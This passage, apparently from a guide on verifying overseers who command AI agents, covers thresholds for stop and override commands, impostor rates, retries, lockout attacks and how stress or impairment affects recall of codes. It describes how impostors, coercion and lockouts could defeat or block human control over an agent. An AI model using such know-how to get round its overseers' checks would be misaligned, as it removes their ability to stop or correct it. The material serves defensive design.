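The 10% figure is an average over all requests to lift a safeguard. An agent can often see that a request is urgent, which may change the odds that it comes from an impostor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests come from impostors, who all claim an emergency so that their requests go through before anyone checks them. If 100 of the 900 genuine requests are also urgent, half of the urgent requests come from impostors.

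If half the requests come from impostors, B for an override rises to 100. The best threshold for a stressed overseer rises to 3.3, and the check refuses about 90% of genuine requests. Its cost per 1,000 urgent requests is 476, compared with 500 for refusing them all, so the operator gains very little by running it.

Urgency counts against the sender only to the extent that impostors claim emergencies more often than genuine overseers do. If 810 of the 900 genuine requests were urgent too, impostors would send only 11% of the urgent ones, and the agent would learn almost nothing from the urgency. An operator can use old logs to find how often genuine overseers claim emergencies, but few operators will have caught enough impostors to know how often impostors do.

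Urgency also makes a false rejection more harmful, as when an engineer's override is refused while a payment system really is down. If the outage made a false rejection five times as harmful, B would fall from 100 to 20 and the check would refuse 69% of stressed overseers instead of 90%. The operator should base that adjustment on something the sender does not control, such as a monitor showing the outage. Otherwise an impostor could lower the threshold just by describing a worse disaster.

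Urgency hardly matters for stop commands. Even if half of these commands came from impostors, the best threshold for a stressed overseer would still accept 90% of the impostors.

Overrides from stressed overseers need more evidence, because changing the threshold isn't enough. Lowering it accepts too many impostors, and raising it rejects nearly everyone. Two independent checks that each have a *d* of 2 have a combined *d* of about 2.8 (the square root of 2² + 2²). With 10% impostors, adding the second check cuts false rejection from 58% to 29%. With 50% impostors, the second check cuts false rejection from 90% to 58%, which is still too high, and a third cuts it to 34%.

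These figures depend on combining the scores. If the overseer has to pass each check separately, a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another, and extra checks can reject more genuine overseers.

Likelihood ratios from independent evidence multiply, so the same approach works for codes. The correct code in the earlier example had a ratio of 70, which is below the 100 an urgent override needs. An *out-of-band check* is confirmation through a separate channel registered in advance, such as a call to a known number. If genuine overseers are 20 times as likely as impostors to pass it, the combined ratio is 1,400. The ratios can't simply be multiplied if the checks share a weakness. For example, a thief with the overseer's phone may be able to both read the code and answer the call.

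### Retries

Letting people try again reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. For a calm overseer giving an override, three independent tries cut false rejection from 24% to 1.4%, because she is locked out only if she fails all three (0.243 × 0.243 × 0.243). An impostor also gets three tries, which raises false acceptance from 1.1% to 3.2%.

Because a false acceptance costs 100 times as much as a false refusal, the extra tries slightly raise the total cost per 1,000 requests, from 325 to 329. They lower it only if the operator also raises the threshold. With a threshold of about 2.85, three tries accept 0.7% of impostors and refuse 8.5% of genuine overseers. Both rates are lower than with a single try, and the total cost falls to 142.

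The operator has to set the threshold for the whole sequence of tries, but vendors' error rates may cover only a single comparison. The contents list for ISO/IEC 19795-1 published by DIN, the German standards body, has separate entries for the errors of one comparison (false match and false non-match) and those of a complete verification system (false accept and false reject). NIST's limit of one in 10,000 is a false match rate, so a system that allows several tries can have a higher false acceptance rate.

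The bigger problem is that tries are rarely independent, especially under stress. If a fingerprint reader rejects an overseer because she placed her finger badly, the next try may well work. If she has burned her finger or panic has made her forget the code, she will probably fail every time. Suppose that 24 of every hundred calm overseers fail, 20 of them for a lasting reason of this kind. Three tries would then reduce false rejection only to 20%. If impostors could vary their attack and keep their tries independent, the cost would rise from 325 to 496. But impostors' failures may also be linked, since a poor photograph that fails once will probably fail again. False acceptance would then rise by less.

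Some evidence suggests that login failures cluster in this way. *Ten Strikes and You're Out* (2003) analysed ten weeks of system logs from 386 users who did not face the usual limit on attempts. Only 10% of login attempts failed. If the failures had been independent, one sequence in a thousand would have begun with three failures, and almost everyone affected would have got in within the next few tries. The paper predicted that allowing ten tries instead of three would cut requests for password reminders by up to 44%. This suggests that more than half of the people who needed a reminder would still have failed after ten tries. The proportion is probably higher among people in an emergency, since these were ordinary users at work.

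The number of tries allowed for a code matters much less to security than people tend to assume. NIST allows up to 100 consecutive failures before a system must disable the credential, and 100 random guesses at a six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The familiar limit of three has little justification. *You Have Three Tries Before Lockout* simulated users' password habits and attacks on an organisation, and found that this limit may well be too strict. A limit helps more when people choose their own codes, because an attacker will try birthdays and 123456 first, but it doesn't stop a thief who already knows the code.

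### How lockouts backfire

A lockout blocks an account after a set number of failed attempts, even if the next attempt is correct. Anyone who knows an overseer's username can therefore block her commands by failing on purpose. MITRE's *Inducing Account Lockout*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, rates the likelihood of this attack as high.

Liu, Squires and colleagues, in *Account Lockouts*, tested a lockout attack with the consent of a multinational company that had more than 5,000 employees. The company set up a test account modelled on an ordinary employee's. Using only public information, the researchers found the login page and sent it about 200 random passwords a minute, which took 13 kilobytes of traffic per second. The account stayed locked for as long as the attack lasted. They then examined 2,066 organisations and found that about 58% of the universities and 77%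 of the companies exposed a login page open to the same attack.

Stricter lockout policies make the attack easier. Liu and colleagues cite a recommendation from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, to lock an account for 30 minutes after five failed logins. Under that rule, an attacker can keep an overseer out indefinitely with only about ten wrong passwords an hour. Multi-factor authentication does not solve the problem because, as Liu and colleagues note, the lockout policy itself is at fault.

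Websites often limit failed logins too loosely or too strictly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms*, found that 131 of 182 sites allowed frequent failed logins without locking or slowing the account. Of the 51 that imposed limits, 28 could block a legitimate user who had the correct password.

For an agent, a lockout is most dangerous when it begins a larger attack. An intruder could lock every overseer's account and then start moving money, knowing that nobody could log in to stop the transfers. A stop command should therefore never depend on an account that failed logins can lock. This is another reason to accept stop commands from a phone or chat channel that the overseer has already paired with the agent.

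Overrides need some limit on guessing. NIST suggests making people wait longer after each failure, from 30 seconds up to an hour, but an attacker can trigger the hour-long wait as easily as a lockout. NIST's rule for biometrics is more useful here. After too many failures, the system disables the biometric and offers another factor if the user has already set one up. Liu and colleagues propose keeping separate pools of login attempts, so that an attacker's failures do not use up the legitimate user's allowance. An operator could do this by counting failures from an overseer's registered devices separately from all others. This would not help overseers who had to borrow a stranger's phone. They would need a different credential or a colleague to give the order.

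### Where the calculation stops helping

The costs in these examples are guesses, and the override results are very sensitive to them. With 10% impostors and a stressed overseer, the false rejection rate is 17% at a cost ratio of 10 to 1, 58% at 100 to 1, and 91% at 1,000 to 1. Two sensible managers could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the harm a wrongful override would do. The result for stop commands is much less sensitive to the costs. If a false rejection were only ten times as costly as a false acceptance, the best threshold would still accept 89% of impostors.

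Given this uncertainty, a single "optimal" threshold suggests more precision than the operator has. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) favours scoring a system over a bounded range of thresholds when the operator can narrow them down but not settle on one. For an override policy, that means agreeing on the lowest and highest plausible cost ratios, then looking for a set of credentials that works tolerably across that range. If no set does, improving the credentials will help more than debating the ratio further.

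Some operators fix the false acceptance rate at, say, 1% to avoid guessing the costs of errors and the proportion of impostors. Brümmer and colleagues sharply criticize this practice. A fixed rate still implies some combination of the two, even if it is unstated, and a badly chosen rate does as much damage as a bad guess about the costs. The rate also holds exactly only for the data the operator used to set it.

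In their experiments, one speaker verifier had an excellent equal error rate of about 0.1% on very clean recordings. But because those recordings differed from its training data, its likelihood ratios were wrong, and at some proportions of impostors it made more errors than a system that ignored the voices. A newer system trained on more varied recordings did much better. NIST bars voice matching for logins, but other biometrics can have the same problem. A fingerprint or typing check trained only on calm people may give misleading scores for a frightened one, and good test results won't reveal this unless some of the test subjects were under stress.

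Attackers also respond to the policy, but the formula treats their share of requests as fixed. If overrides become hard to get by impersonation, some impostors will give up and others will steal credentials. Stolen credentials raise impostors' scores and lower *d*. If the system recalculates B automatically from incoming traffic, an attacker could also raise the threshold by flooding the agent with false stops. The operator should therefore review the costs and shares before changing them, and leave messages from blocked accounts out of the count.

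No threshold can detect coercion, because a coerced overseer's scores come from the same bell curve as those of any other frightened overseer. Any change that makes the check more likely to accept stressed overseers also makes it more likely to accept coerced ones. In the example with 10% impostors, the override check refuses 58% of stressed overseers, so it accepts 42% of coerced ones. Adding a second independent check raises the acceptance rate for coerced overseers to 71%.

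## How stress and impairment affect recall of a code

In the earlier example, a frightened overseer entered her code correctly 70% of the time. Forgetting alone probably doesn't explain so many errors. In laboratory experiments, stress reduces recall only slightly on average, and most of the loss appears ten minutes or more after the stress begins. In the first minute of an emergency, an overseer may well be more likely to mistype her code than to forget it. Drink, exhaustion and head injuries can impair an overseer's judgement even when she still remembers her code.

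### Adrenaline in seconds, cortisol in minutes

The body responds to a threat in two stages. Within seconds it releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, which quicken the heart and make a person more alert. More slowly, hormones from the brain prompt the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Cortisol passes from the blood into the brain, where it acts on the hippocampus, which people need to store and retrieve memories. Shields, Sazma and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Episodic Memory*, put this slower response at about 15 to 60 minutes, with cortisol peaking about 20 minutes after the stress begins.

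The two stages of the stress response seem to affect memory differently. Klier and Buratto (2020), in *Stress and long-term memory retrieval*, write that adrenaline helps people take in new information and cortisol hinders their recall of what they already know. On this account, an overseer who sees her agent deleting files would be unusually alert at first and have trouble remembering her code only later.

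Researchers produce stress in two main ways. In the cold pressor test, a volunteer holds a hand in water at about 0 to 3 °C for one to three minutes, while a control group uses warm water. In the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview, the volunteer prepares a speech, gives it in front of strangers, and then does subtractions aloud while the experimenters interrupt whenever the volunteer makes a mistake. The control group writes about a friend's interview and does subtractions on paper. Some laboratories combine the two methods by filming volunteers during the cold-water test and telling them someone will study the recording. In a typical experiment, people learn a list of words one day and go through the stressful procedure the next, shortly before trying to recall the list.

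These experiments cause far less fear than an armed robbery, so real emergencies may cause larger losses of recall. Shields and colleagues found that experiments with bigger cortisol rises did not show bigger losses, so there is no simple way to estimate the effect of a robbery from the results of cold-water tests.

### How large the loss is

Shields and colleagues pooled 113 studies with 6,216 participants. Most tested how stress affects learning or storage. The 31 studies most relevant to an overseer's code, with 1,410 participants, applied stress shortly before or during recall. In these studies, stressed people scored on average 0.215 standard deviations lower than calm people (95% confidence interval 0.085 to 0.346).

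That is a small effect. Suppose 95 of every 100 calm overseers would remember their code. If stress weakened everyone's memory by 0.215 standard deviations, about 92 would still remember it, with a range of 90 to 94 based on the confidence interval. The effect would have to be about five times as large to bring the number down to 70. This conversion is rough, because it assumes that memory strength follows a bell curve and that people recall a code whenever its strength is above a fixed level. But it suggests that something other than forgetting explains the 70% figure.

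Stress reduced recall of emotional material more than recall of neutral material, by 0.30 standard deviations for negative items and 0.39 for positive ones, compared with 0.14 for neutral ones. Kuhlmann, Piel and Wolf (2005), in *Impaired memory retrieval after psychosocial stress in healthy young men*, found the same pattern in 19 men, whose recall of neutral words did not suffer. This is only a weak argument for choosing a random string of digits, which is presumably neutral, over a child's birthday, which may not be. The experiments mixed emotional and neutral items in the same list, and people may find the birthday much easier to remember in the first place.

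Studies that found a loss of recall seem to have been more likely to be published. When Shields and colleagues corrected for this, their method added only one missing study and the effect remained significant. The literature also looks more contradictory than it probably is, because many experiments are too small to detect the effect even if it is real. An experiment would need about 202 participants to detect even the largest loss that Shields and colleagues could reliably identify, but the average experiment on recall had about 45.

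### Is social stress different?

In *Psychosocial stress has weaker than expected effects on episodic memory* (2022), McManus, Talmi and colleagues found no significant effect of psychosocial stress on recall across 51 studies of memory and related abilities. Psychosocial stress is the kind that a mock interview produces, and they left out experiments that relied on cold water or other physical stressors. They also re-analysed earlier meta-analyses and again found no significant effect.

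The two results are closer than they seem. McManus, Talmi and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Memory and Cognitive Ability*, an earlier version of the same work, estimated the loss of recall at 0.23 standard deviations, slightly more than Shields and colleagues did. But the estimate came from only five studies, three of which found a loss, so it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The non-significant result reflects this limited evidence and does not show that frightened people remember as well as calm ones.

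Social stress could still affect memory less than physical stress does. *The effects of psychosocial stress on item, cued-pair and emotional memory* describes an experiment in which social stress immediately before a test made no difference to how well people recognised words. However, Shields and colleagues compared the types of stressor directly and found no reliable difference in their effects on recall. The distinction matters less for a policy because an overseer in a burning building or facing an angry intruder is likely to experience both.

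The experiment closest to recalling a code found that stress impaired recall. Merz, Wolf and Hennig (2010), in *Stress Impairs Retrieval of Socially Relevant Information*, gave 29 people three minutes to study each of two short biographies, which included telephone numbers and birth dates. In one session, the participants then gave a job-interview speech to a camera, believing that an audience next door was judging them, though the audience was a recording. About 25 minutes after the speech, they answered questions about the biographies. They made more mistakes than in a session without the speech, and the difference was clearest when they had to write the answer rather than pick it from a list.

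An overseer typing a code has to recall it unaided, as Merz and colleagues' participants did with the material they were tested on. But the participants had learned that material less than an hour before the test, so the stress may have interfered with storing it rather than recalling it. Their scores also combined telephone numbers with home towns and life stories, so they don't show how stress affected recall of numbers alone. An overseer who has used the same code for months would probably do better.

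A small average loss in recall could hide a few people who cannot recall the code at all. Among the 19 people whose cortisol rose in Merz and colleagues' experiment, larger rises went with worse recall. McManus and colleagues cite three other studies in which people with strong cortisol responses had large losses. But of the five studies in Klier and Buratto's 2020 review that separated strong responders from the rest, only two found a loss among the strong responders, and one found an improvement. Nobody can yet predict which overseers will forget a code entirely, so an operator should assume that any of them might.

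### Why the timing matters

Klier and Buratto reviewed 13 studies, which included 25 experiments and 962 participants. They report that stress impaired recall in 16 experiments and improved it in two, but their list of results for each experiment seems to show impairment in only 13. In four of those, it appeared only in a subgroup that the researchers chose afterwards.

The delay between the stress and the test seems to explain part of the variation in results. Five experiments tested memory immediately after the stressful procedure, and none found an overall loss. In one of them, stressed men remembered more than calm men. Another 19 experiments tested memory between about 10 and 45 minutes after the stress began, and 11 of these found some loss. Five of the eight that found none tested people aged 56 to 76, so 11 of the 14 experiments on younger adults found some loss. The older volunteers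 had smaller cortisol rises, which may be why stress didn't impair their memory.

Schwabe and Wolf's experiment, which is part of the review, tested recall of the same kind of word lists at three delays after a cold-water stress test. Stress caused no loss immediately after the test, a marginal loss after 25 minutes and a clear one after 90 minutes. This suggests that recall may be poor well after the fright has passed.

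Shields and colleagues expected the delay to matter, but their larger analysis found no sign that it did. However, by their own rule of thumb, they had too little data for that comparison to be reliable. They also describe a theory that stress suppresses unrelated memories from the start because the brain prioritises learning about the threat. If so, the code would be harder to recall straight away. Overall, the evidence slightly favours a delayed loss.

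Even the "immediate" tests came after a procedure lasting one to 15 minutes, so they show little about the first ten seconds of an emergency, when an overseer realises what her agent is doing and reaches for her phone.

If the loss of recall is delayed, it affects the commands that need the most proof. People tend to give a stop command in the first minutes, when recall is probably still good, and a sensible policy requires little proof for that command anyway. Orders to resume or to lift a safeguard often come later, once someone has worked out what went wrong. An overseer who stops an agent at 2:00 and wants to restart it at 2:30 would have to remember her code when her recall is at about its worst.

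One remedy is to ask her to log in soon after the stop and keep that login valid for the next hour, so she doesn't need to recall anything at 2:30. But anyone who takes her phone during that hour can use the login, so this works better when she is in a locked office than when she is being robbed on the street.

### Mistyping and skipping steps

Besides remembering the code, the overseer has to find the right screen, choose the right code if she has several, and press the keys in the right order. These steps depend on *executive function*, the ability to direct attention, switch between tasks and hold back a habitual response.

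Stress seems to harm executive function but not the ability to hold a few digits in mind. In eight studies, McManus and colleagues found that social stress reduced performance on executive tasks by 0.26 standard deviations. In 18 studies of working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while someone uses it, the average effect was almost zero. An overseer might therefore remember a six-digit number from one screen to the next, yet type it into the wrong box. She might also enter the PIN she uses every day instead of her emergency code.

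Like the studies on recall, these studies do not test the first few seconds. But there is reason to expect problems that early, because Shields and colleagues describe a rapid surge of noradrenaline and dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain that executive function relies on most. Cortisol arrives much later. So in the first minute, narrowed attention, haste and shaking hands are probably a greater threat to giving the correct code than forgetting it.

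The chance of a typing error grows quickly with the length of a password. The table shows how often someone who remembers the code perfectly would enter it correctly at three illustrative rates of mistyping, assuming that errors on each keystroke are independent.

| Chance of mistyping each character | Six-digit code, one try | Six-digit code, three tries | 16-character password, one try | 16-character password, three tries |
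|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | Over 99% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 74% | 98% | 44% | 82% |
| 10% | 53% | 90% | 19% | 46% |

A mistyping rate of about 6% would be enough to produce the 70% success rate in the earlier example, even if everyone remembered the code. A 6% rate seems plausible for someone running down a corridor with a phone, but it is a guess, and an operator would do better to measure the rate with her own staff and devices.

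Extra attempts help an overseer who mistypes her code much more than one who has forgotten it, so a limit of three is harsh on someone with shaking hands and a long password. An overseer who has forgotten her code needs to be offered another way to prove who she is before she spends five minutes guessing.

The system can often distinguish a slip from forgetting. One wrong digit or a swap of two neighbouring digits suggests a slip, while four unrelated codes in a row suggest forgetting. The system should use this distinction only to decide when to offer another verification method. It should not tell the sender how close a guess was, because an impostor could use that to work out the code one digit at a time.

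### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to have had people learn a PIN or password and then enter it under acute stress a few weeks later. The estimates above come from word lists, pictures and biographies, so they are only indirect evidence about codes.

*Investigation of the Effect of Fear and Stress on Password Choice* (Fordyce, Green and Groß, 2018) describes the nearest experiments on passwords, two studies at Newcastle University that tested whether frightened or stressed people choose weaker passwords. Neither measured recall. In one, 34 people watched a frightening clip from *The Silence of the Lambs* on one day and a cheerful one from *When Harry Met Sally* on another. In the other, 50 people did mental subtraction, squeezed a handgrip and heard that the experimenters would judge their results, or did easier versions of the tasks.

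After each session the participants chose a password for a website that held their personal data. The second time, the researchers told them they needed a new password because of a security incident. Software then estimated how many guesses an attacker would need. Neither fear nor stress made a significant difference to this number, and the estimated effect of stress was almost exactly zero. This is mildly reassuring for an operator who has to reset passwords during an attack. But Fordyce and colleagues did not measure whether people could remember their new passwords.

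In Shields and colleagues' analysis, people who learned material under stress tended to remember it less well if it was unrelated to the stress. The loss grew with the time since the stress began and became significant after about 22 minutes. An overseer who receives a new code half an hour into an emergency may therefore have trouble remembering it the next day. Beg, Aalilil and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, conclude instead that stress affects recall but not learning. Their review deserves less weight on this point because it covers 65 studies of many kinds of forgetting and does not pool effect sizes.

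Disuse may be a bigger problem than stress. *How Helpful is Colour-Cueing of PIN Entry?* (2014) describes an experiment in which people returned to a website over three weeks to enter a PIN. Significantly fewer people remembered their PIN in the second and third weeks than in the first, whether they used a coloured keypad or a grey one, although nobody had put them under stress. An emergency code may go unused for a year. Governor Ige may have forgotten his login during the Hawaii missile alert as much because of disuse as because of fear.

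Practice helps people remember a code they haven't used for a while, and it may also protect recall from stress. Klier and Buratto (2026), in *Does retrieval practice protect memories against the amnesic effects of stress?*, found that stress did not impair 56 men's recall of word pairs they had repeatedly practised, though earlier experiments gave mixed results.

### Remembering the emergency itself

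Some often-quoted studies report much larger effects of stress on memory, but they tested memories formed under stress. The best known is *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered* (Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues, 2004). According to CBS News' *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, the participants were 509 Navy and Marine officers on a survival course at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. In a mock prisoner-of-war camp, instructors playing the enemy interrogated them under high or low stress. A day later, the officers tried to pick out the people they had met there. In live line-ups, 30% of the high-stress group chose correctly, compared with 62% of the low-stress group.

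A 2004 meta-analysis of eyewitness research by Deffenbacher and colleagues also found that high stress made people worse at identifying faces and recalling details.

The officers met their interrogators under stress and tried to recognise them when the stress was over, so those who failed may never have taken in the faces properly. An overseer, however, learns her code calmly, perhaps months earlier, and has to recall it under stress. The fall from 62% to 30% is therefore not an estimate of how many frightened overseers will forget their codes.

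The survival-school result does matter after an emergency. Suppose an overseer lifts a safeguard because a man in the server room said he was from the security team. If she is asked the next morning to pick him out from staff photographs, she could easily choose the wrong person, even if she had spent a long time with him. The operator should rely on door records and the agent's logs, and treat her account as one piece of evidence among several.

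### Drunk, exhausted, short of oxygen or concussed

The stress experiments show little about impaired overseers because the researchers left out impaired people. In their 2026 experiment, Klier and Buratto required volunteers to avoid alcohol for at least 12 hours beforehand and excluded anyone with a history of neurological disorders. McManus and colleagues limited their analysis to healthy adults aged 18 to 40. Doctors know a good deal about how alcohol, tiredness, low oxygen and head injuries affect memory in general, but applying this to codes involves some guesswork.

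Alcohol mainly interferes with forming new memories and affects old ones much less. During an alcoholic blackout, a person may hold a conversation, walk home and use a phone, then remember none of it the next day. A drunk overseer can therefore often produce the right code while judging risks badly. The next morning she may not remember which safeguards she lifted, or that she lifted any. Overrides should expire on their own after a few hours so that nobody has to remember to cancel them.

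Tired people also tend to keep their old memories, but their attention lapses for seconds at a time, so they miss warnings and skip steps in a procedure. An on-call engineer woken by an alarm at three in the morning is groggy as well. The grogginess can last for half an hour and is worst just after waking, when she is most likely to be giving orders. She may enter her code correctly and restart the wrong agent. A confirmation screen that names the agent and its next action would help her more than a second password.

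Low oxygen is a rarer problem, but it can affect an overseer on a mountain, in an aircraft or near a fire. It often impairs judgement before the person notices anything wrong, and some people feel unusually cheerful. Pilots train in low-oxygen conditions to learn to recognise their own symptoms. If an agent asks "Are you fit to give this order?", an overseer in this state will probably answer with a confident yes, as will many drunk people. A colleague who can hear the overseer's voice is better placed to judge.

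A concussion often removes memories of the minutes around the blow, and sometimes of a longer period before it. Older memories usually survive better, so the overseer is more likely to remember a code she has used for a year than one she changed that morning. She may also forget what she has just done and repeat it. If she authorises an urgent payment twice this way, both orders will carry a valid code. The agent should tell her that it has already made the payment and refuse to make a second one until someone else has checked.

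## Choosing credentials that work in an emergency

The table compares a memorised code with six other ways for an overseer to prove who she is when she needs to give an order within a minute or two. The entries are judgements, and those about codes have much better evidence behind them than the rest.

| Credential | Under stress | After injury or drink | Theft and copying | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
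| Memorised code | Easy to mistype at first, perhaps harder to recall half an hour later | A drunk overseer usually still knows it, a concussed one may not | Anyone who watches her type it can use it, and she won't notice | She can say it in seconds |
| Hardware key | Works if she has it with her | Needs one working hand | Works for the thief unless it also asks for a PIN | She hands it over |
| Registered device, such as a paired phone | Usually in her pocket | A cracked screen or a bandaged finger can block it | Works for a thief who grabs it unlocked | She unlocks it |
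| Button in a secured room | Hard to get wrong | She may be unable to reach it | A stolen door pass may be enough | The attacker has to get into the room too |
| Voice | Shouting and crying change it | Drink slurs it | Software can clone it | She speaks as told |
| Face | Mostly unaffected | Swelling, bandages or an oxygen mask can hide it | A photograph or mask may fool the camera | The attacker holds the camera up to her |
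| Recognition by a colleague | A friend knows her even when she is frantic | A friend may also notice that she is drunk | An impostor may fool the colleague by phone | The colleague may sense that something is wrong |

An attacker who controls the overseer can get almost anything she carries or remembers. Recognition by a colleague is a partial exception, because the attacker may not be able to reach the colleague.

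### A code used once a year

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Forgetting of Passwords*, followed 100 people, mostly students, for about a month. Each person created passwords for eight mock accounts, then logged in to one every day, another every two days, and so on up to every eight days. The website stopped browsers from filling in the passwords and allowed five attempts at each login. Logins succeeded 96.7% of the time with the password used daily, 87.1% with the one used every four days, and 80.2% with the one used every eight days.

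These results closely fit a curve in which the odds of getting in (successes divided by failures) are roughly 30 divided by the number of days between logins, so doubling the gap halves the odds. If the curve held for longer gaps, someone who used a password once a month would get in about half the time, and someone who used it once a year about 8% of the time.

The 8% figure is extrapolated from gaps of at most eight days, and it is probably too low for a code that someone once knew well. The passwords that people used least often were also the ones they had practised least, with only three or four logins in the month. The curve's estimate of the gap's effect therefore also includes the effect of less practice.

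In Gao and colleagues' fuller model, each use of a password leaves a memory trace that fades with time, and the chance of recall depends on the sum of the traces. At the rate of fading they estimated, a use from a year ago counts for about a twelfth as much as one from yesterday. A single login a year ago therefore leaves very little trace, but thirty add up to about two and a half logins yesterday, which in the model would usually be enough for recall.

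Emergency codes are hard to remember partly because of the yearly gap between uses, and partly because most overseers type the code only once or twice on the day they receive it and then put it away. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned short stories as a way to build strong passwords. Four months later, after at most 12 tests, 77% recalled all their stories, which is far better than the forgetting curve would predict.

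The easiest remedy is to use the same code for emergencies and everyday work. An overseer who types it every morning stays practiced and has no second code to confuse it with. The drawback is that more people have the chance to watch her type it, which seems acceptable if the code alone can never lift a safeguard.

Operators who issue a separate yearly code should expect people to write it down. In Gao and colleagues' survey, 57% of participants wrote down at least some of their passwords in daily life, mainly because they feared forgetting them. Once written down, the code becomes a possession, like a hardware key, but a less secure one because anyone who sees the note can copy it.

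Even a well-remembered password is slow to enter. Gao and colleagues estimated that finding the right field and typing the password took about 12 seconds, not counting the time spent recalling it. That is a long delay for an order to stop, though it hardly matters for an order to resume.

### Learning a code so that it lasts

With enough practice, people can learn much harder codes than most security policies assume. In *Towards reliable storage of 56-bit secrets in human memory*, Bonneau and Schechter paid people online to log in to a website 90 times over up to 15 days, supposedly for a psychology study. After entering a password of their own, participants also had to type a random code shown on the screen, made up of either 12 letters or six short words.

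The website taught the code by *spaced repetition*, which means showing learners the same material repeatedly with gaps in between. It began with a third of the code and waited slightly longer at each login before showing the answer, up to ten seconds. People could skip the wait by typing from memory. Once they had done so three times in a row, the website added the next third. Nobody told them that the aim was to learn the code, yet 94% came to type all of it from memory, after a median of 36 logins. The training added less than 12 minutes per person in total.

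Participants then stopped using the code. When they returned, after a median of three days and 18 hours, 46 of the 56 people with letters (82%) and 52 of the 56 with words (93%) recalled it exactly. This difference could be chance. About a fifth of participants said they had stored the code outside their memory, but the others did slightly better, so stored copies do not explain the result.

This is encouraging, but four days is much shorter than a year, and nobody was frightened. Learning the code also took 90 logins, which is a lot to ask of a busy overseer. She could learn a shorter code in far fewer. The full length is meant to withstand an attacker who has stolen a database and can try billions of guesses on his own computers. A third of the code, or two words, would be enough against someone guessing through a login page that limits attempts. Two words give about 457,000 combinations,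 roughly half as many as a six-digit PIN.

### Does practising recall protect it from stress?

The website's delay made people retrieve the code from memory instead of copying it. Psychologists call this *retrieval practice*, and it generally produces stronger memories than rereading. Some evidence suggests that it also protects those memories from stress, which would be useful for an emergency code.

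In *Criterial Learning is Not Enough*, Smith, Davis and Thomas describe the 2016 experiment that raised this hope. Two of them had run it with another colleague. All the participants studied the same material, then half reread it three times and half tried to recall it three times. A day later, stress reduced recall among those who had reread the material but not among those who had practised recalling it.

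Two later studies did not reproduce this protection against stress. Klier and Buratto describe a 2017 experiment by Szollosi and colleagues in which people learned Swahili words and tried to recall them a week later. Stress impaired recall of both the words they had practised and the words they had reread.

The other was Smith and colleagues' own follow-up, in which participants also learned Swahili words, with several rounds of testing, and then either kept rereading or kept recalling them. After a day, stress made no difference to either group, so practice had no loss to prevent. After a week, stress impaired both groups, but those who had kept recalling the words still did better under stress than the rereaders did when calm.

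Klier and Buratto's 2026 experiment is weak evidence that practising recall protects memory from stress. In it, 56 men studied 48 word pairs and showed no memory loss under stress two days later. But all of them had practised recall, so there was no comparison group that only reread the pairs. Stress made no difference to such a group in Smith and colleagues' one-day test, and it might have made none here either. The men also learned rather few of the pairs, which made any loss harder to detect.

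Klier and Buratto suggest that the delay may matter, since their earlier experiment found some effect of stress after seven days. The other results fit that pattern, with practised memories holding up after a day or two but not after a week. If so, the less hopeful results are more relevant to an overseer, who may not have used her code for months.

Some recent evidence points the other way. *Retrieval practice prevents stress-induced inference impairment by restoring rapid memory reactivation* describes an experiment in which people learned overlapping pairs of images and had to infer which images belonged together. Stress made them slower and less accurate a day later, unless they had practised recalling the pairs. But the delay was again one day, and inferring a link between images is quite different from typing a code.

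Retrieval practice helps people remember more under stress than rereading does. Mihaylova (2025), in *Optimizing Memory in Non-Traditional Settings with Evidence-based Learning Strategies*, pooled the available experiments and found an advantage of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.71). The analysis did not confirm that stress itself had an overall effect, so it can't show that practice cancels that effect. For an operator, this matters less than whether practice helps people remember when they are stressed.

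Pastötter, von Dawans and colleagues (2023), in *The Forward Testing Effect Is Resistant to Acute Psychosocial Retrieval Stress*, found that a related technique, taking tests on earlier word lists before learning a new one, improved recall under stress but did not fully protect it. Among 128 students, those who had taken the tests recalled 51% of the new list when calm and 40% when stressed. Stressed students who had only reread the earlier lists recalled 28%.

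An operator who relies on codes should therefore have overseers type them from memory several times in the first weeks and at intervals after that. This practice takes very little effort, but the operator shouldn't count on it to ensure that a badly frightened overseer will remember the code.

### The governor's password

During Hawaii's false missile alert in January 2018, Governor Ige could not log in to Twitter to correct it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *After false missile alarm, Ige couldn’t log on to Twitter* notes that staff commonly run politicians' accounts, so he may never have learned the password. If so, fear and forgetting had little to do with his failure to log in.

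The password plays at most a small part in official accounts. James Wiley, a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), repeated the governor's explanation without endorsing it when he presented the regulator's preliminary findings that month. Hawai'i Free Press' *FCC* (2018) reprints his remarks. The state's inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), does not mention the password.

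The timeline supports that emphasis. The state's emergency agency had posted a correction on Twitter by 8:20, and the governor retweeted it at 8:24. The correction that reached everyone's phones did not go out until 8:45, and it did not depend on the governor's Twitter account. Oliveira attributes that delay partly to having no procedure for a false alert, and partly to a mistaken belief that the agency had to consult the federal emergency authorities first.

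At 8:12 the same morning, a supervisor told the employee who had sent the alert to cancel it. The employee seemed confused and did not respond, so a colleague took the mouse and sent the cancellation. This worked because the colleague was in the room and the terminal was already logged in. If the system had required the first employee's password again, the colleague would have been unable to send the cancellation without it.

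The cancellation stopped the alert from reaching more phones but did not tell anyone that it was false. It was still right to make cancelling easy. Oliveira recommended a faster way to cancel an alert, which the agency installed that day, and a supervisor's password to send one. A policy for agents should draw the same distinction, but a supervisor who needs the password only for missile alerts may well forget it.

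*FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), republished by NPSTC, a US council on public-safety communications, describes the FCC's recommendation that more than one "credentialed person" approve any high-impact alert. The recommendation does not require a password, so a second person with a hardware key would meet it without having to remember anything.

### Keys, phones and buttons

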